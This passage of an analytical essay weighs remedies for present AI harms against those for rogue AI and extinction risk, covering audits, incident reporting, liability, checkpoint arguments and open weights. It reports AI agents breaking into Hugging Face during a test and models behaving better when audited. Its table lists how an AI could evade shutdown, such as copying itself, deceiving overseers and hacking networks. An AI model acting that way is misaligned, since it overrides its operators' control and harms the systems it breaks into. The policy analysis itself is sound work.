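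Brauner and Chan (2023) helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it, and they wrote *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* to answer the complaint that the statement was a distraction. They argue that present harms and loss of control share root causes. Developers don't know how to make AI reliably do what they intend, and competition and weak accountability lead organisations to use it before checking it properly. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used AI-made risk profiles to accuse families of fraud, and its false accusations pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same causes to do far more damage once AI controls much of the economy. They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for making AI safe relative to making it smarter.

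Two problems can share a cause described this broadly and still need different remedies. Researchers could fix the hospital algorithm by giving it a better target than cost. Such a simple fix would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, many of which identified attacking Hugging Face as out of bounds. Better alignment also does not address surveillance that works as its owners intend. Competition is a more convincing shared cause. If every company has to test its models before release, none gains by skipping the tests, whatever dangers they cover.

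Sætra and Danaher (2023) argue in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that businesses already manage very different risks side by side. A chemical company may worry about a spill this year and also about whether its carbon-heavy business will survive for decades. Its managers don't treat concern about one as a distraction from the other. They can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, and they try to match the effort to the risk. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate extinction as unlikely but extremely harmful, and bias as nearly certain but less harmful overall. A critic could accept that framework and still conclude that society should tolerate the risk of extinction for now.

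Sætra and Danaher doubt that everyone would agree to such an exercise. Some critics think choosing which risks to list is already a political act, and Emily Bender has said that people who fear extinction are "not natural allies". But the two sides can cooperate without liking each other or sharing a theory. *Bridging the gap*, a paper by Stix and Maas, borrows the legal idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, a civil rights group worried about biased hiring and an AI safety group worried about rogue agents could both support an audit law.

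Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety as all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would put work on present and future dangers in one field. They argue that the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom politicians treat as an expert. That may well be true, but calling both kinds of work AI safety doesn't make a test for bias any better at finding a rogue agent. Whether a measure helps with both dangers depends on what it does about each.

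### Audits, incident reports and liability

An outside auditor can check a system for bias by running it on many people and comparing its errors across groups. This works because bias shows up in averages and a hiring tool doesn't behave better when it is audited. Rogue behaviour is harder to audit for, because it may be rare and the model may detect the test and behave better during it. Anthropic's first search of its records found about one break-in per 47,000 test runs. At that rate, 1,000 tests would give an auditor about a 2% chance of seeing a break-in, and an even chance would take about 33,000 tests.

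The rate of misbehavior depends heavily on the circumstances, as the 80% rate for Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated rerun shows. A good auditor would therefore look for the situations in which a model misbehaves instead of repeating ordinary tests. The two kinds of audit also require different access. A bias auditor may need a hospital's patient records, while someone investigating rogue agents needs a developer's unreleased models and logs. A law giving auditors access to both would help with both concerns, but separate audits would still be needed.

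Incident reporting suits rogue agents fairly well, because one company's report can lead others to look for similar incidents, as OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure led Anthropic to do. Fortune (2026) had complained in March that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, didn't have to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate. California does require leading developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be a poor fit for events like the Hugging Face attack. It also finds gaps in the European reporting requirement, and cites the RubyGems attack and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal as further examples of the risk that incidents will go unreported.

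Incident reporting does less about bias, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision, let alone that it treats other people better, so there may be no incident to report. A false arrest is easier to recognise, although the police may not say that face recognition led to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports and so reflects journalists' choices about what is interesting. Compulsory reporting would correct some of that, but finding discrimination usually requires statistics on everyone a system has judged.

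Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which compensates the victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. It works best for present harms when the victims can prove what caused their loss. A family wrongly accused of fraud because of a faulty risk profile may be able to do that, while a single rejected applicant often can't. A company broken into by an AI agent also has a fairly good case, since the agent usually leaves records.

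Liability works less well as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1.42 trillion, as Anthropic is, takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $14.2 billion, so liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters, which would restore some of the missing incentive. Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized accidents, but it spreads losses among people who don't all suffer them at once, so it would work poorly for a global catastrophe.

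Audits, reports and liability are therefore all worth having, whether the concern is present harm or future danger. Liability helps the victims of bias more than reports do, but it is less useful than audits or reports against a danger whose damage would be too great for anyone to pay for.

### How present harms could add up

Present harms might also contribute to a catastrophe, in which case preventing them would help prevent it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) develop this idea without assuming AGI in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

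Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI can be a risk factor by changing who has power over whom. Rivalry over AI could become something like a cold war, in which governments skip safety precautions and stop cooperating on other dangers. Large technology companies can resist the states that are supposed to regulate them. In 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe these connections but don't estimate their size, and they mostly set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk.

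The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions, none of which has to be fatal on its own, gradually make society less able to recover, until some event causes a collapse that it can't reverse.

Her example is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For instance, people who trust neither the news nor the government are harder to organise in a blackout.

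Present harms could make a future disaster more dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an enormous attack on power and communications, and a 1% chance that society would never recover if it happened. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.1%. If years of distrust and unemployment raise the chance of never recovering to 5%, the risk of permanent collapse rises to 0.5%, even though the attack is no more likely.

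The argument is weak where it claims that society would never recover. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars. A scenario in which several things go wrong together shows that permanent collapse is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's concern with slow damage to society but doubt that it would be existential. They also worry less about attackers than she does and more about companies and governments using AI to advance their own interests.

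Even so, Kasirzadeh's argument gives people who fear extinction a good reason to care about surveillance and disinformation. She acknowledges that it doesn't cover every present harm. A wrongful arrest deserves a remedy even if it doesn't make civilisation more likely to collapse. A healthier press wouldn't detect an AI agent that is hiding its goals, but it would help indirectly, because governments that trust one another and answer to informed voters are more likely to agree on limits when they need them.

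### Whether ordinary care would be enough

Some critics accept that AI could cause a disaster but think that people would be to blame for it. On this view, work on carelessness, greed and bad regulation makes special work on a takeover mostly unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues, who also reconstructed the distraction argument, call this the argument from human frailty. It has four main premises:

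1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people fail in some way, for example through ignorance, recklessness or malice.
2. If so, reducing those failings reduces the danger.
3. People have good reason to reduce them anyway.
4. If reducing them lowers the danger and is worth doing anyway, scenarios of AI takeover need few resources of their own.

AI might become dangerous without anyone failing. Several research groups could each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combine their results. Someone who holds that a person must fail can call this a collective failing, but if every accident counts as human frailty, that view no longer tells anyone what to do. We may also be unable to reduce the relevant failings. Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, and better management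 won't fix that.

The third premise is true, but the ordinary reasons for care don't justify the extra care that a superintelligence may need. A company can release software with a few faults and fix them after users complain, whereas humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence. The last premise is the weakest, because people often have to study a possible disaster to learn which mistakes would lead to it. OpenAI's staff would not have learned what their agents' early messages meant from general advice to be careful, but they could have learned it from research on how agents might cooperate against their operators.

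A more hopeful argument is that people will get several chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues take it mainly from *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. The essay points out that when one species has wiped out another, the cause was competition for resources, hunting or changes to the environment, and greater intelligence was not the deciding factor. AI does none of these things to people. It depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the entire economy. Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, which has an interest in the conclusion, but his three co-authors are university researchers.

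According to the argument, a threatening superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and people could intervene at each one. The table lists the checkpoints and Swoboda and colleagues' objections.

| Checkpoint | Why people could stop the danger there | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Building a superintelligence | They can decide not to | New abilities are hard to predict, and rival companies would have to agree that they had reached the limit |
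| Supplying its resources | It needs power and chips from people | It could make money on financial markets or deceive people into helping |
| Automating the whole economy | This would take a long time and many separate decisions | It could manipulate the economy that already exists |
| Giving it weapons of mass destruction | Governments can refuse | It could break into military networks |
| Switching it off | People would notice the threat and pull the plug | It could copy itself elsewhere first, or make itself part of systems that people can't do without |

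If people had an 80% chance of stopping the danger at each of five independent checkpoints, it would get past all of them only about once in 3,000 times. But the checkpoints aren't independent, because an AI that can deceive its overseers could pass most of them by the same method. People can also intervene only at checkpoints they notice, and passing one may not look like a decision to anyone. OpenAI's agents worked for eleven days in July before an alert led someone to step in.

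The objections to the later checkpoints, however, assume a machine that is better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and hacking. The argument for those checkpoints is much stronger when AI is weaker, and staff did stop the agents of 2026 once they understood what was happening. The argument therefore supports watching AI closely while it is still weak enough to stop. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on the danger should continue, and object only to making the risk of extinction a global priority. Their confidence that people will see the danger coming depends partly on that research.

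### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for relying on familiar remedies. They expect AI to be important and compare it to electricity or the internet, which changed society gradually because organisations took time to adopt them. They think people can stay in control of AI in much the same way. Of the dangers they discuss, they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative.

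"AI as Normal Technology" bases much of its case against the fear of rogue AI on how organisations adopt technology. It argues that an AI has to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. The paper treats deception as an engineering problem and expects AI to help detect it. It also places the main defences outside the model. Email filters and secure browsers protect people from fraudulent messages whether a criminal or a machine wrote them, and securing power grids would make them harder for both people and rogue agents to attack.

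The break-ins of 2026 count against the claim about adoption. OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face without anyone having decided to trust them with it. They did so during a test, which is supposed to let a company find such problems safely, and Anthropic was already selling some of the models that had broken into real companies. The same incidents partly support the claim about outside defences, since better containment would have prevented most of the harm. But those defences would have to withstand systems that are improving quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly protected even now. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects more broadly that a slow start doesn't make AI the same kind of thing as earlier inventions, though she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that work will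 still be recognisable in 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. They support some measures regardless of how AI develops, including whistleblower protection, incident reports, early warning systems and support for a free press. Someone who expects a superintelligence could accept nearly all of these. They also favour open models and competition, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

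In 2026 they kept the framework but stated its limits more clearly. In May, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledged that an attacker, unlike a business, needn't wait for slow organisational change before using AI. They still preferred resilience to restrictions on what companies may release, and named transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground. In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, breaks the pattern, a possibility he thought people should take seriously.

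By November, Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and argue for a broad set of defences, including alignment. They want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to be central. They no longer claim, if they ever did, that familiar remedies are enough. Many forecasters now expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, which is the sort of break Narayanan makes an exception for.

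### Where the remedies conflict

Some measures help with one danger and make the other worse. When a company releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download, study and alter the model. Outside researchers can then look for bias without asking permission, and small companies don't have to depend on a few large ones. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on open release, which make sense for preventing an AI beyond human control, could hinder transparency and action against monopolies. But nobody can recall an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous. Open release can also add to present harms, because people can strip the safeguards from an open image model and use it to make sexual deepfakes.

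In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions would achieve little because the public can get models nearly as capable as the best ones within a few months. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a short delay, which would give defenders time to prepare and testers time to look for signs of rogue behaviour. Closed weights do not guarantee safety, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed.

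Pausing development and regulating uses protect different people. A pause doesn't help someone whom an existing tool has rejected for a job. Rules on uses, such as the EU's duties for hiring software, don't cover a model that a company is still testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The July petition by AI company staff called for an international effort to pace development, according to The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

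A legislature could pass laws to slow AI development as well as laws to regulate its uses, and a slower pace would give regulators time to catch up. The two approaches conflict mostly over power. To enforce a pause, governments would have to monitor large amounts of computing power and decide who may use it. Brauner and Chan welcome such monitoring as democratic control. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that it would concentrate power in a few companies and officials, and they think spreading power out is the best protection against people who use AI to exploit others. They also object to restricting companies for what criminals might do with their products. That objection has much less force against a pause meant to prevent rogue AI, because the company itself builds and runs the system. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their case against drastic measures doesn't extend to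 laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

The most ordinary conflict, and perhaps the hardest to avoid, is over testing time. If evaluators get two weeks with a model before its release, a day spent testing whether it rates women's job applications lower leaves one less day to test whether it can copy itself to another computer. Richards and colleagues similarly worry that researchers might have to answer questionnaires about existential risk when they could be checking whether their models reinforce bias.

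Dividing the work would help. Many biases depend on who uses a model and for what, so the best place to look for them is often the hospital or employer that uses it, where testing would have a separate budget and more time. Dangerous abilities need testing earlier, before release and preferably before a company lets the model work unsupervised on the company's own computers. But some biases come from the model itself, and a developer can fix these once, before thousands of employers build on the model. Evaluators would have to look for these biases in the same two weeks as they test for dangerous abilities.
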